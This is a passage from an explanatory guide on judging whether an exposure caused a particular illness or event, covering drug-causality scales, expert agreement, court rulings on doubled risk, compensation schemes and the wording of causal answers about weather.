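| Disease with the marker | 1.1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Disease without the marker | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

If a patient has the marker, the probability that X caused the illness is much higher than the overall 33%. This doesn't hold if X only adds the marker to illnesses that people would have had anyway.

A more specific diagnosis can have the same effect. In March 2021 some countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Dawid and Musio recount that the overall rate of clots among vaccinated people was lower than in the general population, so attention moved to a rare type of clot in the brain. They saw no evidence of causation for that type either, but European regulators soon listed unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect. The overall clot rate alone would have hidden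 this side effect.

### The Naranjo scale

Many drug-safety specialists use a standard checklist instead of calculating odds. One of the most common is the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) lists the scale's ten questions. An answer of "unknown" to any of them scores zero.

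| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes explain it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
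| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite," 5 to 8 "probable," 1 to 4 "possible," and 0 or less "doubtful." The scale includes a placebo question because it was meant for controlled trials as well as ordinary patients, according to LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs.

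Suppose we accept that there are conclusive reports of Lipitor causing diabetes. Juanita gets 1 point for those reports, 2 more because her diabetes began after she took the drug, and 1 more because a blood test confirmed it. She loses 1 because diabetes has other common causes. Her total is 3, which counts as "possible."

The point for the blood test is hard to justify, because the test shows that she has diabetes but not why. The Liverpool tool, a later flowchart based on the Naranjo scale, corrects this. It counts laboratory evidence of how the drug caused the reaction, but not tests that only confirm the reaction, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017).

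The scale also does not include a risk ratio. Juanita would score 3 whether Lipitor multiplied the risk of diabetes by 1.2 or by 10. So her score is not a probability, and an AI system should not convert it into one.

Some scales cover only one kind of injury. LiverTox's *Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM) in Drug Induced Liver Injury* (2019) describes one that gives points for clinical signs, blood tests and scans specific to liver damage.

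### The WHO-UMC categories

The other widely used system comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Assessors don't add up points but choose the category that best fits the case:

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping the drug, a specific and recognized reaction, and, if necessary, a positive re-exposure |
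| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping; re-exposure not required |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | More data needed |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Too little information, or contradictory information |

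Ha, Kim and colleagues apply a stricter rule in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), calling a causal link "certain" only if the reaction returned when the patient took the medicine again. They found such a return in only 6,228 (0.4%) of the 1,484,350 cases in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 reports. By contrast, Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, expects the reaction to return only "if it was appropriate" to give the medicine again, according to its *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013).

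Under the strict rule, a fatal reaction to a first course of a drug can never be "certain," however good the other evidence is. Doctors also have good reason not to repeat a drug they suspect of causing serious harm. An AI system that finds a case labeled "probable" should therefore not assume that the assessors had serious doubts, because "probable" may have been the highest category available.

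### How often human assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Mouton and colleagues report that in the original study of the Naranjo scale, kappa for pairs of assessors was between 0.21 and 0.37 with unstructured judgment and between 0.69 and 0.86 with the scale. Two later studies comparing the scale with less structured judgment found no such advantage.

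Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors judge 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. For each case, two used the WHO-UMC system and the other two used the Liverpool tool. Pairs using WHO-UMC chose the same category in 71% of cases (kappa 0.61), while pairs using the Liverpool tool did so in 46% (kappa 0.27). In the earlier *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven of the tool's developers did better on 37 published cases, with an overall kappa of 0.43, but the kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.31 to 0.96.

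Most of the disagreement was about questions that need judgment. In the South African study, pharmacists and clinicians differed over how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event and whether there was objective evidence of a mechanism. One pharmacist gave seven of the nine "yes" answers on mechanism. One assessor also tended to favor "probable," another "possible," and another "unlikely."

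Assessments of whether a drug caused a reaction also vary with the algorithm used, according to Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017). In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, they had four judges apply ten algorithms to the same 44 hospital cases.

Practice and discussion seem to help experts agree. Ha and colleagues' three experts missed their target for agreement in a first pilot. After discussing how to interpret the criteria, their agreement reached 0.64 in a second pilot and 0.76 in the main study. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* reports almost the same pattern, with a final kappa of 0.75. Heckmann and colleagues report that their two assessors agreed on every question in all 150 cases. This is so far above the other results that it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

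Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the assessors were right, since they might share mistaken assumptions. An AI system that cites an expert's category should name the method and, if possible, say whether other experts agreed.

### What to ask before giving a figure

A user's first message rarely contains enough to choose a reference class, let alone to judge the mechanism. For an illness, an AI system should usually ask some of these questions:

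| Question | How the answer helps |
|---|---|
| What is the exact diagnosis, and when did symptoms begin? | Defines the outcome and shows whether the timing is plausible |
| How much X were you exposed to, when, and for how long? | Picks out studies of a similar exposure |
| If X is a drug, why were you taking it? | May reveal that the illness being treated explains the event |
| What are your age, sex and medical history? | Narrows the reference class |
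| What else could have caused this, such as smoking, other medicines or an infection? | Shows which other explanations need checking |
| What happened when you stopped or changed the dose? Have you taken it again since? | Gives evidence from your own body |
| What did any tests show? | May reveal a marker or a missing step |

The system shouldn't ask every question in every case. For the man with lung cancer who handled asbestos and smoked, it should ask when he started the work, how heavy the exposure was and how much he smoked, and then look for studies of workers with similar histories. It has no reason to ask whether he improved after leaving the job, because a tumor doesn't disappear when the exposure ends.

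Many users won't know the answers. The system can then give separate figures for the main possibilities, or average over them as in the example of the untested gene carrier. If a missing fact would change the answer completely, the system should name that fact and explain how the user could find it out. It should never suggest taking a suspected drug again as a test, because a second reaction could be worse than the first.

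## How courts and compensation schemes turn probabilities into decisions

A drug-safety assessor can stop at labeling a case "possible", but a judge has to decide who wins. *An epidemiologic view of causation* (Dreyer, 1994) notes that the law requires decisions even when no one understands the true cause. Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a probability into a decision.

In an ordinary civil claim, where one party sues another for money, the claimant must show that X more likely than not caused the harm. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. *Epidemiological Uncertainty, Causation, and Drug Product Liability* (Goldberg, 2014) defines the standard as a probability of more than 50%.

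A short calculation shows where the 50% comes from. Let p be the probability that X was the cause, a the harm done by a mistaken "yes," and b the harm done by a mistaken "no." Saying "yes" is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means when

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly taking money from a defendant is exactly as bad as wrongly refusing it to a claimant, the threshold is 50%. Other decisions have other thresholds. Suppose a patient has a severe rash and could easily switch to another drug. If staying on a harmful drug would be nine times as bad as giving up a harmless one, the threshold is 10%. A 35% chance that the drug caused the rash is a good reason to switch, but it isn't enough to win a lawsuit.

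Medical experts may testify to a "reasonable medical certainty," a phrase that obscures the threshold because it sounds close to 100%. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) reports that most courts take it to mean only a preponderance of the evidence, and that practicing physicians have no equivalent term. If a user uploads a doctor's report containing those words, the doctor may have meant only that the claim is more likely true than not, with a probability as low as 51%.

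The term "statistically significant" causes the opposite confusion. The usual test measures how often a result at least this extreme would occur by chance if X had no effect, but Goldberg warns that lawyers sometimes think scientists accept a cause only when they are 95% certain of it. Significance also depends on the size of the study. A risk ratio of 1.2 can be significant in a huge study, even though it gives a fraction of risk of only 17%, while a best estimate of 3 may not be significant in a small one.

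### The doubling-of-risk rule

In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and sued. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a lawyer's list of rulings, quotes one of these cases, *Cook v. United States* (1982). The court wrote that if vaccinated people have more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people, there is "a greater than 50% chance that a given GBS case" is attributable to the vaccine. The plaintiff has then met the burden of proof.

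The threshold is a relative risk of 2 because, at that ratio, exactly 50% of the risk among exposed people is attributable to the exposure. In an example from Laleng and Feeny's *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (2022), 50 of 1,000 exposed people fall ill, compared with 25 of 1,000 unexposed people. A patient picked at random from the 50 therefore has an even chance of having been harmed by the exposure.

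The *Cook* court applied this reasoning separately to people who fell ill at different times after vaccination. If the ratio is 8 for people who fell ill in the third week, their fraction of risk is 88%. If it is 1.5 for people who fell ill in the twelfth week, theirs is 33%. An average ratio for the whole period would be wrong for both groups.

The best-known statement of the rule comes from the 1995 appeal ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. Two boys were born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the boys' studies had to show that mothers who took the drug were "more than twice as likely" to have children with such defects. It added in a footnote that a claimant whose studies showed a smaller increase in risk could combine them with other evidence about the case,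 but the boys' experts had none. According to Goldberg, nobody has established that Bendectin causes birth defects, and American regulators approved it again in 2013 under a new name.

The judge in the 1984 Agent Orange litigation, which concerned a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, also limited the rule to cases in which "epidemiological studies alone are relied upon." Other courts have dropped that qualification. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), another swine flu case, the court reasoned that a ratio of 2 or less means the vaccine was not the probable cause. That doesn't follow, because the fraction of risk usually gives only a minimum for the probability of causation.

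The rule is easier to justify when it helps the claimant. If the study is free of confounding and the claimant resembles the people in it, a risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50%. In *Theofanis v. Sarrafi* (2003), experts testified that a negligent act had made the injury two to three times as likely. The jury awarded no damages, and an Illinois appeals court ordered a new trial.

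Some judges have also used the threshold of 2 when the question was whether X can cause the disease at all. In *Allison v. McGhan*, a 1999 case about breast implants, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony based on a ratio of 1.24, which it thought too close to 1 to take seriously. A ratio that low may well be due to confounding. But if researchers had firmly established it, the implants would account for at least 19% of the cases among women who had them, which would mean that implants can cause the disease.

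### Courts that refused a fixed threshold

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, about 2,000 people sued over cancers and other illnesses. The trial court excluded most of the expert testimony about how much radiation ten test plaintiffs had received. According to Judge McKee's appeal opinion, the trial court then ruled against them because they could not connect their tumors to the accident. Part of its analysis used a "doubling dose," the amount of radiation that doubles a person's background risk of a cancer.

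According to Tortini, the Third Circuit rejected the doubling-dose analysis in *In re TMI Litigation* (1999), but the ten test plaintiffs still lost because they had too little evidence of their dose. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit reversed a ruling that had used a similar analysis against people who lived near the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. Radiation can cause cancer at doses well below the doubling dose, so the doubling dose is a poor test of whether radiation *could* have caused someone's disease.

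State courts disagree too. In 1997, the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that a doubling of risk is relevant but not required, while the Supreme Court of Texas required epidemiological evidence to show a doubling. A lower Texas court wrote a year later that there was no such requirement. In 2002, a federal judge in Kansas observed that most courts require a risk ratio above 2, but questioned their reasoning.

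The leading British case is *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, about a woman who died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs closely linked to asbestos. Asbestos dust at the factory where she worked had raised her risk 18% above that from the ordinary air in her town. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith wrote that a claimant can prove causation by showing that the exposure "at least doubled the risk." (Laleng and Feeny point out that she probably meant "more than doubled," since a ratio of exactly 2 gives a probability of exactly 50%.) In the Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Rodger wrote that courts should not follow this guidance. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to using such evidence when the possible causes are alternatives.

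None of these remarks is binding, because the case didn't depend on them. British courts have a special rule for mesothelioma, under which an employer is liable for materially increasing the risk. The employer had to pay full damages for an 18% increase, which corresponds to a fraction of risk of only 15%. The argument continues for other diseases. Laleng and Feeny report that in 2021 the Ministry of Defence was still arguing that a man's claim over multiple sclerosis must fail "as a matter of law" unless his exposure had more than doubled his risk.

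An Australian case shows that even a doubled risk may not be enough to prove causation. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v Peterson* (2011), a man had a heart attack while taking the painkiller Vioxx. The trial judge accepted that the drug roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack and found for him. The appeal judges reversed the decision because his age and other risk factors could also explain the heart attack.

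The manual on scientific evidence for American judges has become more cautious over the years. Its first edition (1994) gave a ratio above 2 as the threshold for concluding that an agent was more likely than not the cause. The second (2000) said that lawyers could adapt the ratio to the 50% standard, but that specific causation is a legal question which epidemiology does not address. In the third (2011), Green and colleagues listed what the conversion from a ratio to a probability takes for granted:

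- The study is valid, and the claimant resembles the people in it.
- The agent doesn't merely hasten the disease.
- The agent acts independently of other causes.
- The agent doesn't protect some people while harming others.

In the toxicology chapter of *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), Eaton and colleagues report that hepatitis B multiplies the risk of liver cancer by about 10, the food contaminant aflatoxin multiplies it by about 3, and the two together multiply it by about 60. The two causes don't act independently, so the fraction of risk due to aflatoxin depends on whether the person has the virus. For someone without the virus, the fraction is 67%. For someone with it, aflatoxin raises the risk from 10 to 60 times the background level, so the fraction is 83%. The ratio a court should use therefore depends on the claimant's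 other exposures.

Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) finds that much of the manual's epidemiology chapter carries over from the third edition to the fourth. The main addition is a short discussion of genetics. If a plaintiff has a gene variant linked to the disease, according to the chapter, courts should check that the variant causes the disease, that it can do so without the exposure, and that it could explain this plaintiff's illness. In the toxicology chapter, Eaton and colleagues tie an expert's certainty to the strength of the research at the dose in question and to whether other causes are present, rather than to a single ratio.

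### The Lipitor litigation

Courts often decide general causation first, because a claim fails if X cannot cause the disease at all. For example, the federal judge in South Carolina who handled the Lipitor claims rejected the evidence of general causation for doses up to 40 mg and left the question open for 80 mg.

The judge then considered whether the drug had caused diabetes in particular women. Sanders and colleagues describe a "Ms. Jones," loosely based on one of the claimants. Her expert, who had an M.D. and a Ph.D., was ready to say that Lipitor caused her diabetes. But she was at an age when diabetes becomes more common, was heavy for her height, had high blood pressure, and had a diabetic parent. In the real case, the judge excluded the expert's opinion because the expert had not adequately explained why Lipitor was responsible rather than the patient's other risk factors. In 2017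 he dismissed the remaining claims because the plaintiffs lacked admissible evidence of specific causation, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2018.

The women lost because they could not show that Lipitor had probably caused their own diabetes. The judge never ruled out that the drug can cause diabetes at 80 mg, so an AI system would be wrong to summarize the case as a finding that it doesn't.

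Experts usually try to show what caused a person's illness through "differential etiology," in which they list the possible causes and eliminate them until one remains. Wong and colleagues call the term a legal invention. Doctors make a differential *diagnosis*, which identifies the disease rather than its cause. Sanders and colleagues complain that courts often treat differential etiology as logical deduction when it is a statistical inference.

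When many cases have no known cause, ruling out the known alternatives may not show that X probably caused a particular case. Suppose that among 100 exposed patients, X caused 20 cases, smoking caused 10, and unknown causes account for 70. An expert who establishes that a patient never smoked has eliminated the only known alternative, but X caused just 20 of the remaining 90 cases, or 22%. In *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021), about a weedkiller and a cancer for which roughly 70% of cases have no known cause, the Ninth Circuit accepted testimony that ruled out unknown causes. Eaton and colleagues note that the expert relied on clinical experience, published research and medical records. Such evidence may be good, but the argument for causation depends mostly on it.

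For a few diseases, there is almost no alternative cause to rule out. Eaton and colleagues cite an early study in which workers exposed to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, had 97 times the usual risk of a rare liver cancer, which means the exposure accounts for 99% of their risk. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, is by definition caused by asbestos. But Tortini points out that doctors often can't distinguish it from other kinds of lung scarring, so the parties dispute the diagnosis instead of the cause.

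Families claim that acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol, causes autism and attention deficit disorder in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. A trial judge excluded their experts on general causation, but a federal appeals court in New York ruled in July 2026 that she should not have excluded three of the five, according to Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026). The blog, which is openly hostile to plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that the court should have required better data. The appeals court itself wrote that any causal relationship is "quite uncertain" and that it was not deciding the question. Its ruling is about whether experts may testify, so an AI system should not cite it as evidence that the drug causes autism.

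### Can statistics alone prove one person's claim?

Suppose 1,000 people are watching a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this example in 1977 to attack the idea that civil proof is just a probability above 50%. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, but most people would think it unfair to make him pay on that evidence alone. The same evidence applies to the 499 who bought tickets. If it were enough, the organizer could sue everyone and collect 1,000 admission fees when only 501 were owed.

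A claimant who relies only on a risk ratio seems to be doing the same thing. Lord Rodger made this objection in *Sienkiewicz*, arguing that statistics by their nature don't deal with the individual case, so a judge needs something more, though not much more. He thought a strong association between a drug and a condition might be enough if the claimant had developed the condition immediately after taking the drug.

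The best reply is that the rodeo organizer could have kept better records, such as ticket stubs, and we may reasonably hold that against him. Most cancer claimants could not have kept comparable evidence, because most diseases, as Eaton and colleagues put it, "do not wear labels documenting their causation." If a court insists on individual evidence that cannot exist, the defendant always wins. With a valid risk ratio of 10, that would be the wrong result for at least nine out of ten claimants.

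Evidence that seems specific to one case also depends on frequencies. We believe an eyewitness because people who had a clear view are usually right. A rash that returns when a patient restarts a drug is convincing evidence that the drug caused it only because rashes seldom return at that moment by coincidence. Goldberg argues that epidemiologists can adjust a group's risk for one person's risk factors, so statistical and personal chances differ less than some judges have supposed.

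The objection is still right that a claimant should produce better evidence if it is available, or explain why not. Tortini mentions a 2025 trial in Illinois over colorectal cancer and the heartburn drug Zantac, in which the plaintiff had not taken a test for a genetic mutation that might have explained the disease. The jury found for the manufacturer. Juries don't give reasons, so the missing test may not have decided the case, but it was a fair point to raise.

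The reply also doesn't justify paying everything or nothing. Suppose 300 people fall ill near each of two factories, and that in both places the fraction of risk equals the probability of causation. The first factory's pollution has a risk ratio of 1.5, so it caused 100 of the illnesses, but its owner pays nobody. The second factory's pollution has a risk ratio of 3, so it caused 200, but its owner pays all 300 people. Even though every court has applied the standard correctly, the first owner pays too little and the second pays too much.

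Legal scholars such as David Rosenberg have proposed paying each claimant in proportion to the probability of causation. Sanders and colleagues report that most courts have resisted this, and their own example shows how easy the calculation is to get wrong. It awards 25% of the damages to someone whose risk rose by 25%, but that person's total risk is now 1.25 times the baseline, so the increase makes up only 20% of it (0.25/1.25).

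### Schemes that pay on a probability

Legislators and employers can choose other thresholds. *Epidemiology as Legal Evidence* (Gastwirth, 2005) notes that workers generally need less scientific certainty to qualify for workers' compensation than plaintiffs need in other settings. Two schemes for nuclear workers with cancer base payment on a calculated probability.

Since 2000 the United States has paid people who developed cancer after working on its nuclear weapons. Government scientists first estimate each worker's radiation dose from badge readings and other records. A computer program then combines the dose with results from cancer studies to calculate the fraction of the worker's cancer risk that is due to radiation. Because the dose and the studies are uncertain, the program produces a range of values. The government pays if the upper 99% confidence limit of that range is at least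 50%. A successful claimant receives $150,000 and medical care.

This rule resolves nearly all uncertainty in the worker's favor, so a worker can qualify because scientists know less about the case. Suppose the best estimate of the risk ratio is 1.54 for two workers, so the fraction of risk is 35% for both. The first worker's records are poor, and the upper limit of the ratio is 3.7. The corresponding fraction is 73%, so the first worker is paid. The second worker's records are excellent, and the upper limit is 1.8, which gives a fraction of 44% and no payment.

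The British nuclear industry and its trade unions set up a different scheme in 1982. It uses the best estimate and pays in steps:

| Estimated probability that radiation caused the cancer | Share of full compensation |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 40% to just under 50% | 75% |
| 30% to just under 40% | 50% |
| 20% to just under 30% | 25% |
| Under 20% | Nothing |

The scheme is roughly proportional but deliberately generous, since every step pays more than the bottom of its range would justify. Both schemes treat the fraction of risk as the probability of causation. If radiation sometimes hastens a cancer that would have happened anyway, their figures may be too low.

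Some schemes don't calculate a probability for each claimant. Since 2017 the US vaccine compensation program has presumed that a seasonal flu shot caused any case of Guillain-Barré syndrome that began 3 to 42 days later, unless the government shows that something else did. These claimants don't need to prove that the shot doubled the risk, as the plaintiffs in the swine flu cases had to.

### One claimant under different rules

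Suppose a worker with cancer has lost $100,000, the probability that radiation caused the cancer is 35%, and there is no other useful evidence about the case. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that a successful claim under the upper-limit rule pays the whole loss.

| Rule | Payment to this worker | Payment to 100 such workers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil court, more than 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Strictly proportional scheme | $35,000 | $3.5 million |
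| British nuclear scheme | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Upper-limit scheme, upper limit 73% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Upper-limit scheme, upper limit 44% | $0 | $0 |

Radiation caused about 35 of the 100 cancers, at a cost of $3.5 million. Only the proportional scheme pays the right total, but it pays every worker the wrong amount, since each should have received either full compensation or none. The court compensates none of the 35 people whom radiation harmed. The upper-limit scheme can pay all 35, but only by also paying the 65 people whose cancers had other causes.

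All of these results are compatible with the same 35% figure. The rules differ in which mistakes they allow, and science can't determine which mistakes are acceptable. A government can more easily afford to overpay some former nuclear weapons workers than a small company can afford to pay for illnesses it probably didn't cause.

### What an AI system needs to know about the decision

If a user asks whether radiation caused this worker's cancer, an AI system can report the 35% probability without knowing why the user is asking. But it needs to know what the answer is for before turning that probability into a "yes" or "no". "Probably not" is a fair summary of 35%, but it would be bad advice if it led the worker not to apply to a scheme that would pay.

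The system also needs to know who has the burden of proof. Laleng and Feeny imagine Donna, who develops a blood clot in her leg after a long flight. Her accident insurance excludes clots caused by long flights, and a study finds a risk ratio of 1.7, which gives an attributable fraction of 41%. Insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so on this figure alone Donna's claim would succeed. If she sued the airline instead, she would have to prove that the flight caused the clot, and she would lose on the same figure.

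The burden of proof sometimes moves from the victim to the defendants. Suppose two hunters carelessly fire at the same moment and one pellet hits a bystander. Each hunter is 50% likely to have fired it, so the bystander couldn't prove a case against either. A draft from the American Law Institute (2005), which writes influential summaries of American law, shifts the burden to the defendants in such cases if the victim sues all of them and can't reasonably be expected to prove which one caused the injury.

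The outcome also depends on the country and the disease. In *Sienkiewicz*, a 15% fraction of risk was enough for full damages because the disease was mesothelioma. A claim for another cancer with the same fraction and no other evidence would normally fail in a British court.

Users may also cite decisions that weren't about specific causation. For example, a chemical in someone's well may exceed the legal limit, but that doesn't show that it made anybody ill. Limits are meant to prevent harm, and Eaton and colleagues explain that regulators often set them by taking a dose with no observed effect and dividing it by ten once or more. A payment from the vaccine program also doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness, because the program may have presumed causation.

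Often the most urgent decision is whether to get legal advice. The son or daughter of the man who smoked and handled asbestos may have only a few years to bring a claim. If an AI system says "no" because the probability looks like 35%, and the family gives up, they could lose compensation they were entitled to. They would lose only an afternoon if it suggested talking to a lawyer and the claim turned out to be weak. By the threshold formula, even a fairly small chance that they have a claim is enough reason to suggest a lawyer.

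## Choosing the form and wording of an answer

Once an AI system knows the probability and the decision that depends on it, it still has to write the answer, and the same research can support very different sentences. Suppose a user asks whether climate change caused last week's heat wave. One study has found that heat this extreme now comes about once in 20 years in the user's region, compared with once in 80 years in the preindustrial climate. The risk ratio is 4 and the fraction of risk is 75%. A second study, which took the weather pattern as given, has found that warming made this heat wave 1.2°C hotter. The system could answer in any of five forms:

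| Form | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The class of events | "Heat waves like this one are now about four times as likely." |
| The fraction of risk as a probability | "There is a 75% chance that it would not have happened without climate change." |
| A lower bound or range | "The chance that it would not have happened without climate change is at least 75%." |
| Size or timing | "Climate change made it about 1.2°C hotter." |
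| A verdict against a threshold | "Yes, if the standard is more likely than not." |

### The case for and against each form

Most advice on communicating climate science favors speaking about the class of events. The National Academies consider the yes-or-no question "not well posed" because "cause" has several meanings. Asking whether such an event *could* have happened without climate change doesn't help much, since the answer is generally yes. The Academies find it more informative to ask whether events this severe are becoming more or less likely. Phillips (2026) recommends a similar question in *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists. With this kind of question, an AI system can report what researchers measured without making further assumptions about the individual event.

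If a system describes only the class of events and won't say whether X caused this one, the user has to work that out alone, usually knowing less than the system does. This refusal is also hard to apply consistently. Climate Central's *How do we know the role of climate change in weather events?* (2025) says that attribution science doesn't show whether climate change caused an extreme event, but also says that the June 2021 heat wave in western North America would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Under the but-for test, if an event would have been impossible without X, then X caused it. If a very large probability ratio justifies a "yes," a ratio of 10 should justify "very probably" on the same assumptions.

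World Weather Attribution's guide for journalists, *Reporting extreme weather and climate change*, is also too cautious about causation. In it, Clarke and Otto write that we would not say cigarettes caused a heavy smoker's lung cancer, only that the damage from smoking made it more likely. But if smokers get the disease at ten times the rate of non-smokers and there is no confounding, at least nine in ten of their lung cancers would not have occurred when they did without smoking.

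Giving the fraction of risk as a probability answers the user's question, and the user can compare the figure directly with a decision threshold. People also naturally think about what would have happened otherwise, especially after a loss. However, the 75% is exact only if there is no confounding and warming never prevents such heat, and even then it can be the wrong figure. It covers all heat waves above the temperature threshold, including some that passed it by several degrees and would have passed it without warming. If last week's heat only just reached the threshold, and the same weather would have been 1.2°C cooler without warming, it would have fallen short. The 75% is the right answer if the only information available is that a heat wave passed the threshold, but the system also has the temperature data showing how far this one passed it.

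A lower bound is safer when only group data are available. If a disease has a risk ratio of 1.5 and the study is sound, "at least a third" is correct even if the exposure prevented some cases or hastened others. But most people want a best guess. They may take "between 33% and 100%" to mean that nobody knows anything, and they tend to drop "at least" when they repeat the answer. They may also wait for a larger study to narrow the range, which it would not do.

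An answer about size or timing avoids the choice between "yes" and "no." This helps with heat waves, since warming now contributes to all of them and a bare "yes" would apply to every one. It is also easy to combine with a physical explanation, such as warm air holding more moisture, and people generally find mechanisms more convincing than correlations. But the figure alone doesn't show whether the difference mattered. An extra 1.2°C sounds trivial but may have pushed a hospital's cooling system past its limit. For some questions there is no useful figure, because a rash either appears or doesn't, and the average number of years of life people lose to an exposure doesn't show how many one patient lost.

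A verdict is most useful to somebody who has to act. If the answer states the threshold, a reader facing a different decision can apply a different threshold. But a verdict is the same "yes" at 51% and at 99%, and a user who passes it on to relatives will probably leave out the threshold, so the answer should also give the probability.

An answer can combine these forms, and two are usually enough. For weather, giving both the size of the effect and the change in chance corrects most of the misunderstandings that either would cause alone. For an illness with only group data, the lower bound is the most defensible figure. A verdict makes sense when there is strong evidence about the particular case or when the user has described a decision.

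### How people understand causal statements

Psychologists have found that people often prefer one compelling cause to several. They explain Einstein's achievements by his genius and leave out his hard work and luck. When buildings collapse in an earthquake, most people blame the shaking and overlook the buildings' poor design. In a study of a wildfire in the Sierra Nevada, people mostly named causes close to the fire, such as lightning, arson and forest management, and did not mention climate change.

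A user may take "yes, climate change" to mean that nothing else was involved, and may take "there were other causes" to mean "no". The simplest way to make both misreadings unlikely is to name two causes together and explain how they combined, as in "A stalled area of high pressure brought the heat, and warming made it hotter."

People also tend to look for causes that are enough to produce the event. In one set of experiments, participants read about chains of events, such as a youth setting fire to a shrub, the wind fanning the flames and a forest burning down, and rated how well each step explained the outcome. Their ratings depended more on how probable the outcome was once the step had happened than on how probable it would have been without the step. Attribution studies estimate the difference that a cause makes, so a scientist and a listener can agree on every fact and still disagree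 about the word "cause." Hannart and colleagues warn that some people take any causal statement about weather to mean that the cause was necessary, while others take it to mean that the cause was sufficient. An AI system can avoid this ambiguity by stating the comparison, as in "without the drug, you would probably not have had the rash."

The word "likely" causes a different confusion, because it can describe either the size of an effect or the strength of the evidence. The National Academies contrast the invented 80% result mentioned earlier with a much smaller one:

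| Best estimate of the fraction of risk | Confidence interval | Same result as a risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.95 | 5 (1.1 to 20) |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1.11 (1.05 to 1.18) |

The 0.8 is a large but very uncertain effect, and the 0.1 is a small, well-measured one. "Scientists are confident that climate change played a role" describes the 0.1 better than the 0.8, although most people would take it to mean the effect is large. "Climate change was likely the cause" fits the 0.8, but many people would take it to mean the evidence is good.

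Formal statements often contain both kinds of likelihood. Swain and colleagues give the example of a 95% likelihood that global warming raised an event's probability by a factor of at least 2.86. The 95% describes how sure the researchers are that the factor is at least that high, while a factor of 2.86 corresponds to an attributable fraction of 65%. Someone who remembers only "95%" may mistake it for the chance that warming caused the event.

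An AI system should state the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence in separate sentences. For an estimate of 0.8, it could write: "The best estimate is that climate change accounts for 80% of the risk. The evidence is weak, though, and the true figure could be as low as 10%."

AI systems should also explain conflicting results. When researchers showed focus groups several different estimates of climate change's role in the California drought of 2011 to 2017, many members of the public fell back on what they already believed. The same could easily happen with Britain's 2018 heat wave, which news reports described as both "at least twice as likely" and "thirty times as likely." According to Clarke and Otto, the smaller figure was for three days in Oxford and the larger for the whole summer across southeast England. A system that finds both figures should give the one closer to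 the user's question and explain the other in a sentence.

### Attempts to standardize the wording

One proposed solution is a fixed vocabulary, which Lewis, King and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Toward Calibrated Language for Effectively Communicating the Results of Extreme Event Attribution*. They argue that single numbers confuse the public. Their example is a study of the high Coral Sea temperatures that accompanied the 2016 bleaching of the Great Barrier Reef. The study's headline result was that climate change had made such heat at least 175 times as likely, and news coverage largely ignored the uncertainties. Lewis and colleagues doubt that anybody would have acted differently if the figure had been 100.

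They propose choosing a phrase according to the lower end of the confidence interval:

| Risk ratio | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | Virtually certain the event would not have happened without climate change |
| Above 10 | Very much more likely due to climate change |
| Above 2 | More likely due to climate change |
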